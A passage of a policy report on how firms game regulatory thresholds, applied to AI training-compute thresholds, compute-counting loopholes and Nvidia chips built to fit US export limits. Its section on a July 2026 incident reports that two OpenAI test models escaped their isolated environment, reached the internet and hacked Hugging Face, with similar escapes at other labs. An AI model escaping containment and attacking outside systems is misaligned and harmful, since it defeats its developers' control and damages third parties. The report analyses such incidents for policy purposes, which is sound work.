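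The choice of companies mattered even more. An earlier draft, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* (Dharmapala, 2016), reported an excess of 257 over the 1,334 expected. That count included companies that had crossed the threshold in the past. Once a company crosses $75 million, it remains subject to the rule until its float falls below $50 million, so a company that has slipped back to $70 million saves nothing by staying there. The later version leaves out 1,508 yearly figures from such companies. The draft also estimated a compliance cost of $4 million to $6 million per company, which the later version omits.

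Nearly all the bunching occurred between 2003 and 2009, which had 146 of the 151 extra cases. The estimate for the later years is only five, and it is precise enough to rule out more than 44. Bunching may have declined because auditors learned to do the work more cheaply, or because companies stopped fearing that stricter rules would follow. An investigator with data only from 2010 onwards would have concluded that companies ignored the threshold.

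Ewens and colleagues also examined how companies kept their float down. When the rules applied, companies just below a threshold had more debt than those just above it and paid shareholders more through dividends and buybacks. They released more bad news in the second fiscal quarter, when the float date falls, but not in the third. Neither their investment nor the share of stock held by insiders changed significantly.

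Real changes like these can still be gaming. The company owed more and its outside shareholders held less, but the business itself stayed the same, and there is no obvious reason why its internal controls would need less checking.

Other companies reached the same result by relabelling shares. Float leaves out shares held by "affiliates", a category that covers managers, directors and large shareholders. The cutoff for a large shareholder is usually 10%, but some companies use 5%. Gao (2016), whose work Dharmapala summarises, compared the reported float of 716 companies with a benchmark calculated from ownership data. Those likely to face higher costs under section 404 counted more of their shares as affiliated. This didn't require any shares to change hands, and the definition was loose enough that many of these companies probably broke no rule.

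Researchers disagree about what the pile-up implies for the cost of the rules. Ewens and his co-authors put the total cost of the disclosure and control rules at 4.1% of the median company's market value. To reach that figure, they assumed that companies reduce their float entirely by replacing shares with debt, and they took the cost of carrying too much debt from earlier research. Dharmapala considers these assumptions strong and thinks the modest pile-up casts doubt on claims of a heavy burden, but accepts that the pile-up could also be small because reducing float is expensive.

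### Research spending in China

Chinese tax law gives companies a reason to land above a threshold for research and development (R&D) spending. Since 2008, those that qualify as high-technology enterprises have paid corporate income tax at 15% instead of the standard 25%. To qualify, a company must, among other things, spend at least 6% of its sales on R&D if it is small, 4% if it is medium-sized and 3% if it is large.

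The tax saving can exceed the cost of the extra research needed to qualify. Suppose a large company has sales of 1 billion yuan, taxable profits of 60 million and a research budget of 28 million. Spending another 2 million on research would bring its research spending to 3% of sales and could save it about 6 million in tax. The company would gain even if the extra research were worthless, and would gain more if it could relabel 2 million of existing costs as research instead.

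Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used administrative tax records to find out how many companies relabelled other spending as research. Companies bunched just above the thresholds, as expected. Chinese accounts included research spending in a broader category of administrative expenses, so the researchers looked in other administrative costs for money that companies had moved into the research total.

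Chen and his co-authors found that companies' administrative expenses other than research, as a share of sales, dropped abruptly at the thresholds. Relabeling would produce such a drop, because a company that reports 2 million yuan of office costs as research must report 2 million less in other administrative expenses. A company that truly does more research has no particular reason to cut those other expenses just as it reaches 3%.

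The drop is good evidence of relabelling, but it does not show how much of all reported research was relabelled. To estimate that share, the study used a model in which real research raises a company's later productivity and relabelled spending does not. It estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled, and that doubling research would raise productivity by 9%. The 24.2% figure is less certain than the drop in the accounts because it depends on how well the model describes what research does for a company.

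### Earnings just above zero

A company that loses one dollar is hardly different from one that earns one dollar, but investors and managers pay attention to the difference, and loan agreements sometimes depend on reported profits. A company close to zero profit therefore has a reason to raise its reported profit slightly, even where no law sets a threshold.

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, examined the annual earnings of American companies. They divided each company's earnings by its market value at the start of the year, to make large and small companies comparable, and counted the companies in narrow ranges of the resulting ratio. Unusually few companies had small losses, and unusually many had small profits. Changes in earnings from the previous year showed a similar jump between small decreases and small increases.

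In a smooth distribution, the count in each bin should be close to the average of the bins on either side, so they measured how far each count departed from that average and compared the difference with what chance would produce. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies that would have had a small loss managed their earnings to show a profit, and that 8% to 12% of companies that would have had a small decrease in earnings managed them to show an increase. These percentages apply only to companies that were already close to one of these thresholds, and don't measure how common the practice was among companies in general.

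A company can manage its earnings by changing its conduct, for example by cutting its advertising in December. It can also lower its estimate of how many customers will fail to pay, which is lawful if the estimate is reasonable, or record a sale that never took place. Burgstahler and Dichev found signs that companies had used both cash flow from operations and changes in working capital, such as stock and unpaid bills, to manage earnings, but the distribution of reported earnings alone could not distinguish lawful choices from false reports.

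Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, found jumps in the distribution of reported earnings at zero, at the company's recent earnings and at stock analysts' forecasts. Zero appeared to matter most. Companies that seemed to have pushed their earnings just over a threshold did worse afterwards than comparable companies under less pressure. This would happen if they had shifted profit from the next period into the current one, for example by bringing sales forward.

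Dharmapala points out that research in this tradition does not formally estimate a counterfactual distribution. Its estimates of the share of companies that managed their earnings therefore depend on rougher assumptions than the figures for public float.

#### Did the researchers create the jump?

Durtschi and Easton (2005) raised a more basic objection in *Earnings Management? The Shapes of the Frequency Distributions of Earnings Metrics Are Not Evidence Ipso Facto*. They argued that the jump at zero could come from dividing earnings by share price and from how researchers selected their samples.

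Suppose one company earns one cent per share and another loses one cent. Investors usually pay less for companies that lose money, so the first company's shares might cost $4 and the second's $1. Divided by share price, the profit is 0.25% and the loss is 1%. If the bins are half a percentage point wide, the profit falls in the first bin above zero, but the loss falls outside the first bin below zero. Across thousands of companies, this effect would make small losses relative to share price less common, even if no company had manipulated its accounts.

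Sample selection could have a similar effect. A researcher who divides earnings by the share price at the start of the year must leave out every company without that price. If this excludes companies with small losses more often than those with small profits, the remaining sample will have a gap below zero.

Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) replied in *Do Scaling and Selection Explain Earnings Discontinuities?* that neither problem accounts for the jump. Much of the disagreement is about unscaled earnings, where the jump is harder to see. Durtschi and Easton took this as a sign that scaling had created the jump. Burgstahler and Chuk answered that unscaled figures mix companies of very different sizes, for which one cent per share means very different things, and that this mixing can hide a real jump.

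The reply makes it unlikely that the jump is only an artefact, but the objection still limits what the shape of the distribution can prove. Durtschi and Easton showed that a gap just below zero can arise in more than one way, not that companies leave their earnings alone. The case for earnings management is therefore stronger where other evidence supports it, such as the poor later performance that Degeorge and colleagues found. Researchers who studied the $75 million float threshold could draw firmer conclusions because they used raw dollar values and could compare years with and without the rule.

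### What carries over to AI developers

The company studies suggest some predictions about AI. In each case, how companies responded depended on what they could easily change and what others could check. French employers could understate their headcount because no one verified it. American companies could not misstate their share price so easily, so they changed their debt or the list of insiders. In China, the boundary between research and administration was vague enough for companies to move costs across it.

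Training compute has the weaknesses of both the French and Chinese measures. Developers calculate it themselves, outsiders can rarely check it, and people can dispute which computations count. False reporting and relabelling are therefore at least as plausible as smaller training runs as responses to a threshold. Developers' revenue is closer to the figures in the earnings studies, because auditors examine it and accounting rules limit how far a company can shift sales between years.

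The methods carry over less well than the predictions, because data on AI are much poorer.

| | French headcounts | American public float | AI training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases available | About 200,000 manufacturers a year | 21,848 yearly figures between $50 million and $150 million | 33 models on Epoch AI's list of those at or above 10^25 FLOP |
| Independent check | Social security records of individual workers | Share prices and ownership data | Usually none that outsiders can see |
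| Evidence from before the rule | None in these studies | Ten years of company reports | Two publicly known models above 10^26 by April 2025 |
| Change over time | Similar size pattern from year to year | Similar average and spread in both periods | World AI compute grows about fourfold a year |

The most obvious problem is the shortage of cases. In the float data, about 13% more companies than expected were just below the threshold. If developers responded equally strongly to a compute threshold, and 30 models would ordinarily have fallen just below it, the law would add four. A count of 30 commonly varies by five or six through chance, so nobody could detect the extra four. The expected number would have to exceed 200 before a 13% excess clearly stood out, even if every compute total were exact. Developers choose the size of a training run directly, so they might respond much more strongly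 than companies did at $75 million, but only a very large response would show up in a few dozen models.

Better records could partly make up for small samples. Askenazy and his co-authors learned more by comparing two counts of the same workforce than they could have from the peak alone. The social security records were reliable partly because workers' pensions depended on them. A cloud provider's bills might be a similarly reliable record of compute, since the provider needs them to get paid, but outsiders do not normally see them.

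Developers' revenue has the advantage of being audited, but private companies need not publish their accounts. The $500 million threshold matters only to companies that have trained a frontier model, and few of those are likely to be near it in any one year. Auditors also did not prevent the behaviour that Burgstahler and Dichev described, much of which may have been lawful.

A before-and-after comparison would be much harder for compute than for float. Dharmapala could use the 1990s as a guide to the 2000s because the distribution of float had barely changed. Few developers could afford 10^26 operations before California's law took effect, so there is almost no earlier distribution to compare with. More models had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 before August 2025, but the EU had adopted its law in 2024, and some developers may have planned around it. To account for this kind of anticipation,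 Ewens and colleagues checked that their results held without the two years before each change. The same check for AI would remove most of the models.

Early evidence will still matter, because companies bunched below $75 million mainly in the first seven years, and AI developers may likewise react most while compliance is unfamiliar and they expect stricter rules. An investigator should also exclude developers that have already trained a model above 10^26, since they remain frontier developers under the American state laws. Dharmapala's first estimate was too high because it included companies in a similar position.

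## Training compute: what is counted and what can be kept out of the count

The laws set training compute thresholds in arithmetic operations, but they only partly specify which operations count toward a model's total. Several of the boundaries are as vague as the one between research and administration in Chinese companies' accounts, so a developer near a threshold may be able to choose a way of counting that keeps its model below the threshold.

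### Two ways to calculate a total

A developer can calculate training compute from the model or from the chips. For the kind of model behind most chatbots, the calculation from the model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and N then includes only the active ones.

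The calculation from the chips is

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 110 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 9.24 × 10^24 FLOP, about 8% below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The run uses 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, so at full speed the chips would perform 2.59 × 10^25 operations. The developer's monitoring software shows that the chips ran at 40% of that speed, so the second formula gives 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, about 4% above the threshold.

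Both figures can be right. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. In this run, the repeated work adds an eighth to the total. The chips performed those operations, but the model learned nothing extra from them, so the first formula leaves them out. The AI Act refers to the "amount of computation used for its training", which could mean either figure. The Commission's guidelines accept both methods, provided the developer believes its estimate is within 30% of the true total. A developer could therefore lawfully report the lower figure.

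An outsider who knew the number of chips and the length of the run would still have to guess the utilisation, and a guess of 35% would put the total at 9.1 × 10^24 operations. The total also depends on the number format. Many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same month could produce totals that differ by a factor of two. California's definition, as the California Department of Technology reproduces it, treats all "integer or floating-point operations" alike, whatever their precision.

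### Which work belongs to the model

The AI Act's recitals are explanatory passages that help courts interpret its binding articles. Recital 111 covers computation across all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training (the main training run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's definition lists the original run and later modifications but has no such test of purpose.

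*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that make a model more capable without a matching increase in its total training compute, and proposes fixes to the rules. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote it before California passed SB 53, and their US example is Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order, since revoked, that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

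| Computation | EU AI Act and Recital 111 | California SB 53 | Repair proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Count it in the US only above 15% of the original compute |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | None |
| Training a "teacher" for distillation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Regulate the student if its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
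| Expanding an earlier model | Probably counts | Probably counts, as a material modification | Lower the threshold to allow for a saving of 20–76% |
| Discarded runs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Computation at the time of use | Does not appear to count | Not mentioned | Add an equivalent amount of training compute |

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make a model follow instructions. If fine-tuning did not count toward a compute threshold, a developer could stop the main run just below the threshold and call the rest of the training fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos thought counting all fine-tuning would be impractical. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, and fine-tuning typically took less than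 1% of the original compute.

They looked instead for the smallest amount of extra training with a detectable effect. Their source was the research behind the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates a language model's prediction error to its size and training data. In those data the error varies by about 1% through chance, so they required an improvement of 2%. Since the error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, compute has to rise by a factor of

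0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%. They rounded this up to 15% and proposed that fine-tuning should count, whether a developer does it in one stage or several, only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute.

This rule would create a new notch inside the count. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 14% of that compute would have used 1.03 × 10^26 operations, but its official total would remain 9 × 10^25. At 16%, the official total would jump to 1.04 × 10^26, so developers would have a reason to bunch just below 15%. The 15% figure also reflects general improvement in prediction, and a developer can sometimes improve particular skills with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

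California avoided this problem by counting all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% dates from 2023. The choice matters more now because developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how well they score. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, while learning from one takes about six. If the model writes ten tokens for every one it learns from, it uses 20 operations per parameter on writing for every six on learning. A developer that applied the 6 × N × D formula only to the tokens used for learning would leave out 77% of the computing. California's definition includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both writing and learning.

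### Synthetic data and distillation

Suppose an older model with 200 billion parameters wrote 2 trillion of the 14 trillion tokens in the earlier example. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them took 8 × 10^23 operations. Adding these raises the total from 9.24 × 10^24 to 1.004 × 10^25, so under Recital 111 the new model is just above the EU threshold. Under California's definition, which does not mention generated text, the extra operations might not count.

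The recital does not specify how to divide shared work. If the developer used the same text to train four models, it might add the full 8 × 10^23 operations to each model's total or only a quarter of them. Adding a quarter brings the total for the model in the example back down to 9.44 × 10^24.

Distillation raises a harder problem, because a smaller "student" model trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" can approach the teacher's ability with much less training than it would otherwise need. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving at up to about tenfold, but their evidence varies widely. Some of it concerns size, such as a student 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and compute does not necessarily fall in proportion to size. In their comparison of models with equal performance, the best distilled ones needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. For MiniMA, which was distilled from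 a Llama 2 model, the factor was 50.

Savings also depend on whether the new model has to beat the old one. In one set of reinforcement learning experiments that reused earlier systems, researchers needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier system but only two to five times less to surpass it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

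A developer could also train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it in-house and release only a student model, trained on its outputs, that falls below the threshold. Under SB 53, training the teacher would make the company a frontier developer, but the student would not be a frontier model, so releasing it would not require a transparency report. In the EU, the operations used to generate training material with the teacher probably count toward the student's compute as synthetic data generation. The AI Act does not address whether any of the teacher's own training counts too.

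One proposed fix is to regulate every student model whose teacher is above the threshold. This would track ability fairly well, but if a small company trained a model on the outputs of another company's chatbot, the model's regulatory status would depend on a compute total the company could not check. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a team of only six people developed Orca, a student of OpenAI's models. Their alternative is a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The student's developer would then need to know only its own total, but the rule would depend on the factor of ten, which is uncertain.

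### Models built from earlier models

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new, untrained parameters and then training the result. The larger model needs less training than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos found reported savings in training compute of 20% to 76%. The highest figure comes from DeiT-B, an image model. The same method saved 39% on BERT-Base and 60% on GPT-Base, both small language models. Frontier models are thousands of times larger than these, so their savings may be quite different.

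For expanded models, they suggest lower thresholds of 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. But if each technique had its own threshold, regulators would have to know which techniques a developer had used, and the developer would gain by describing an expansion as something else. The rule would also lose much of the simplicity that made compute attractive as a measure.

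Adding up the compute from each training stage is easier. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then expands it and trains it with another 6 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. The EU's reference to "cumulative" computation and California's reference to material modifications both seem to require this addition.

California's wording is weaker when two companies each use half of the training compute and only the combined total passes the threshold. The model's total includes the original run, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Read literally, this means the finished product is a frontier model but neither company is a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule would cover the second company, because it added as much compute as the first had used.

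### Discarded runs and computation at the time of use

Developers sometimes have to restart a failed training run. If the run in the earlier example had crashed a tenth of the way through and the developer had restarted it from scratch, the two attempts would have taken 1.02 × 10^25 operations, of which only 9.24 × 10^24 would have contributed to the final model. California's definition refers to "the original training run", which suggests that a failed attempt does not count. Recital 111 is less clear, because the developer intended the failed run to produce a capable model. It is also unclear whether small experiments count, since developers use them to find the settings for the main run.

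There are good reasons to exclude failed runs from the count. A crash doesn't make a model more dangerous, and a developer can't predict one when estimating in advance whether it will cross the threshold. The exclusion would still need a definition of failure, because a developer might write off a run as an experiment and then use what it produced to start the next one.

Computation at the time of use is a larger gap. A model can often give better answers if it reasons at length or produces many answers and keeps the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The effect extends further in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the usual computation can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

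One paper proposes converting extra computation per request into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the training total. A model trained with 10^24 operations that used 1,000 times the usual computation per request would then count as if it had been trained with 10^26. The paper raises two difficulties. The extra computation makes every request more expensive, so developers may have little incentive to use it to stay below a threshold. Enforcement would also be hard in mathematics and coding, where hundreds of fairly small models could qualify.

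A more basic difficulty is that the amount of computation used to run a model is not fixed. Customers can choose how long the model reasons, and the developer can raise the limit long after release. If this computation counted toward the threshold, a developer could not know before training whether the rule would cover it, and letting developers know this in advance is one of California's aims for its definition. A rule that tested the finished system would handle this better than a more elaborate count.

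### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish attributed this to better algorithms and supported a lower threshold. Many models used "considerably less", according to Anthropic's announcement as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). McCandlish said the figure included reinforcement learning and other training after the main run.

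The news led at least one outside analyst, Vladimir Nesov, to revise an estimate of the training compute for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov had put it at about 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. Nesov now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which by the 6 × N × D formula gives about 7 × 10^25. Nesov also now assumes a 16-bit number format instead of 8-bit, and lower utilisation. None of the earlier assumptions was unreasonable, but revising them cut the estimate by a factor of about four and moved it below California's threshold.

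Anthropic did not give totals for individual models or explain how it counted compute. "Most" also allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks that Opus 5.5 and the larger Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded 10^26. Anthropic did not say whether its totals include the compute used to generate text or train teacher models. This could matter for Opus 4.8, which Nesov speculates may have learned partly from a Mythos model.

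The disclosure is evidence that capable models now fall below 10^26 operations, but not that Anthropic deliberately kept them below it. Compute is expensive, so a developer has a reason to use less of it when its algorithms improve. Nesov guesses that the improvements of 2026 had about the same effect as tripling compute. If so, a developer could match a model that took 2.4 × 10^26 operations by using 8 × 10^25, whether or not any law applied.

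If Anthropic has ever trained a model above California's threshold, it also had little to gain from keeping other models below it, because doing so would spare it little more than a transparency report for each release. A model at 6 × 10^25 would still be well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer avoiding the 10^26 threshold would normally stop just short of it, whereas many of these models used considerably less compute. Such a developer would also be unlikely to support a lower threshold, though it might do so because a lower threshold would cover more of its rivals.

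Dated plans for training runs could show whether a developer stayed below the threshold because of the law. If a developer had planned a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations and cut it to 9.5 × 10^25 after its lawyers pointed out the threshold, the law caused the cut. The cut would be gaming if the developer used uncounted work to make up the lost ability. If the developer had always planned to use 6 × 10^25 operations because that was the cheapest way to reach the desired performance, the law probably had no effect.

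Records of computation outside the official totals would also help detect manipulation. Chen and colleagues detected relabelling in China by looking for drops in other expenses. A comparable sign here would be a sudden rise in computation used to generate text or train unreleased teacher models when the law took effect, while the official totals settled just below 10^26. Better algorithms alone would not produce that pattern. A change in the threshold would provide another test, because developers avoiding the old one would probably move their totals to just below the new one.

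Better algorithms may also help explain why fewer models seem to have exceeded 10^26 than Epoch AI forecast. Some developers have apparently improved their models with less compute than expected.

### The Hugging Face incident

The compute threshold also affects which accidents a developer has to report. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself disclosed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, and that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes within days. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state considered the hack to be below SB 53's "reporting threshold", which could refer to the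 severity of the incident or the size of the models.

The statute shows that severity was enough to exclude it. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
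- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A break-in that injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage can be reportable only under the deception provision. The models got past OpenAI's controls, but this would be reportable only if they had deceived OpenAI and the episode had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk.

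The proposed remedies also concern what counts as an incident. Constantin reports that OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, but no specific change to the compute threshold. They would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

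Compute may have been a second reason. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 was amended to exclude models below the compute threshold, one of several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. A model still in training may not yet have used 10^26 operations, even if its developer already counts as a frontier developer. Neither the statute nor the Governor's recommendations show whether OpenAI's two models had passed that total, so the official sources establish only that the definition of an incident was a sufficient reason.

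The public might have learned less about the incident if it had been reportable, because SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law (summary in LegiScan, *Bill Text*). The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

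If legislators widened only the definition of an incident, the reporting rule would still not cover models trained with less than 10^26 operations. All four kinds of incident involve a frontier model, so a developer would not have to report losing control of a smaller one, even if someone died as a result. According to McCandlish, the rule would therefore exclude most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

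## Chips designed to fit export limits

Outsiders can rarely tell why a developer's training run stopped where it did. Chips are easier to study, because manufacturers publish their specifications and customers can test what they buy. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the fastest AI chips to China, and it has published the thresholds that define them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, responded several times by making a weaker version for Chinese customers that fell below the thresholds then in force, and said openly that it was doing so.

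These thresholds are very steep notches. Officials reviewed most applications to sell restricted chips to China under a presumption of denial, so crossing a threshold could shut a chip out of the entire Chinese market.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

TPP is usually the same whichever number format a chip uses, unlike a count of operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is 15,832 either way. If the formats give different results, the highest is used as the chip's TPP.

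*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, excludes two other ways of distorting a chip's performance figure. It uses the chip's theoretical peak, taken from the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so nobody has to estimate utilisation. It also ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse data, where the chip can skip zeros.

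Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts that do the computing and use modern, non-planar transistors.

Two other measures describe how fast data moves. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters most when thousands of chips train one model together. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory, and it often limits how fast a trained model can produce text.

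### The 2022 thresholds and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted a chip only if it had both an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second and a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP. Nvidia's A100, then its standard chip for AI, met both thresholds, with a processing score of 4,992.

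The export limits covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to change only one specification. Within weeks it was offering the A800, which matched the A100's processing speed but had slower links to other chips, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In 2023 it did the same to the newer H100, cutting its links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The resulting H800 had a TPP more than three times the threshold.

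The rule counted data going in and out through all of a chip's connections except those to memory. Both chips appear to be 33% below the threshold when their connection to the host computer is left out. Including it brings the A800 to 464 gigabytes per second and the H800 to 528, which puts the H800 only 12% below the threshold.

The effect of the slower links depended on how much time the work spent on communication between chips. If one training step takes 80 milliseconds of calculation followed by 20 of communication over these links, replacing H100s with H800s would increase the communication time to 45 milliseconds and make the step 25% longer. Engineers can recover some of that time by running calculation and communication simultaneously. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its widely admired V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

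### The 2023 revision, the H20 and the RTX 4090D

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the interconnect threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that threshold. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800.

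Slower chips could need one too, depending on their density. The bureau worried that buyers would simply combine many small chips, each below 4,800, into an equally powerful system. The 2023 thresholds for data-centre chips worked like this:

| TPP | Performance density at which controls began |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | None |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 |
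| 4,800 or more | Any density |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a reported TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the point where the density threshold tightened. It was a cut-down H100 of the same size, about 814 square millimetres, which gave it a density of 2.9. At the same speed, a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres would have reached the density threshold of 3.2 and needed a licence. The circuits Nvidia had disabled still took up space, so they lowered the density without adding speed.

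The H20 had only 15% of the H100's processing performance, which severely limited its use for training. But the revised rule did not restrict how fast data moved. The H20 kept the H100's 900 gigabytes per second between chips, and its memory bandwidth was 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100.

A chip typically has to read all of a model's active parameters from memory to produce each token. If these take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 57 times a second and an H100 48 times. The H20 could therefore produce text faster for a single user, even though it has a seventh of the H100's processing power. This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once for all of them, and calculation then limits its speed.

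Nvidia also adapted a gaming card. The 2023 rule exempted chips that were not "designed or marketed" for data centres, provided their TPP was below 4,800. The RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023 Nvidia announced the RTX 4090D for China, with fewer active processing cores and a TPP of about 4,710, which was 1.9% below the threshold and 11% below the original card.

The notch was smaller for gaming cards than for data-centre chips. A card above 4,800 could still go to China under a licence exception if the seller notified the bureau and received no objection within 25 days. The exemption depended on how Nvidia sold the card, because a chip with its density of about 7.7 would have needed a licence as a data-centre product.

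### The H20 loses its exemption

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule had not restricted either kind of bandwidth. The government imposed the new requirement by direct instruction to Nvidia and did not change the published performance thresholds.

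Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in that quarter, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments. Within months, the government said it would grant licences after all. Still, the episode showed that designing a chip to a published threshold is risky when officials can restrict it by letter after production.

### The rules of 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into practice in January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

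The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. That is roughly right for TPP, which is 6.7 times as high, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times as high.

| Chip | Rule | Measure | Chip's value | Threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
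| A800 | 2022 | Interconnect, all connections (GB/s) | 464 | 600 | 23% below |
| A800 | 2022 | Processing score | 4,992 | 4,800 | 4% above |
| H800 | 2022 | Interconnect, all connections (GB/s) | 528 | 600 | 12% below |
| H800 | 2022 | Processing score | 15,832 | 4,800 | 230% above |
| H20 | 2023 | TPP | 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% below |
| H20 | 2023 | Performance density | 2.9 | 3.2 | 9% below |
| RTX 4090D | 2023 | TPP | about 4,710 | 4,800 | 1.9% below |
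| H200 | 2026 | TPP | 15,832 | 21,000 | 25% below |
| H200 | 2026 | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,800 | 6,500 | 26% below |
| MI325X | 2026 | TPP | 20,918 | 21,000 | 0.4% below |
| MI325X | 2026 | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 6,000 | 6,500 | 8% below |

The MI325X is closer to a threshold than any other chip in the table, but AMD did not design it to fit. AMD launched the chip in 2024, more than a year before the threshold existed. The bureau fitted the threshold to the chip, which it named as an example of what the new policy should cover. The exact margin depends on rounding. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a company blog post, gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800, based on 1,300 trillion operations per second. AMD's more precise figure of 1,307.4 trillion produces the 20,918 in the table.

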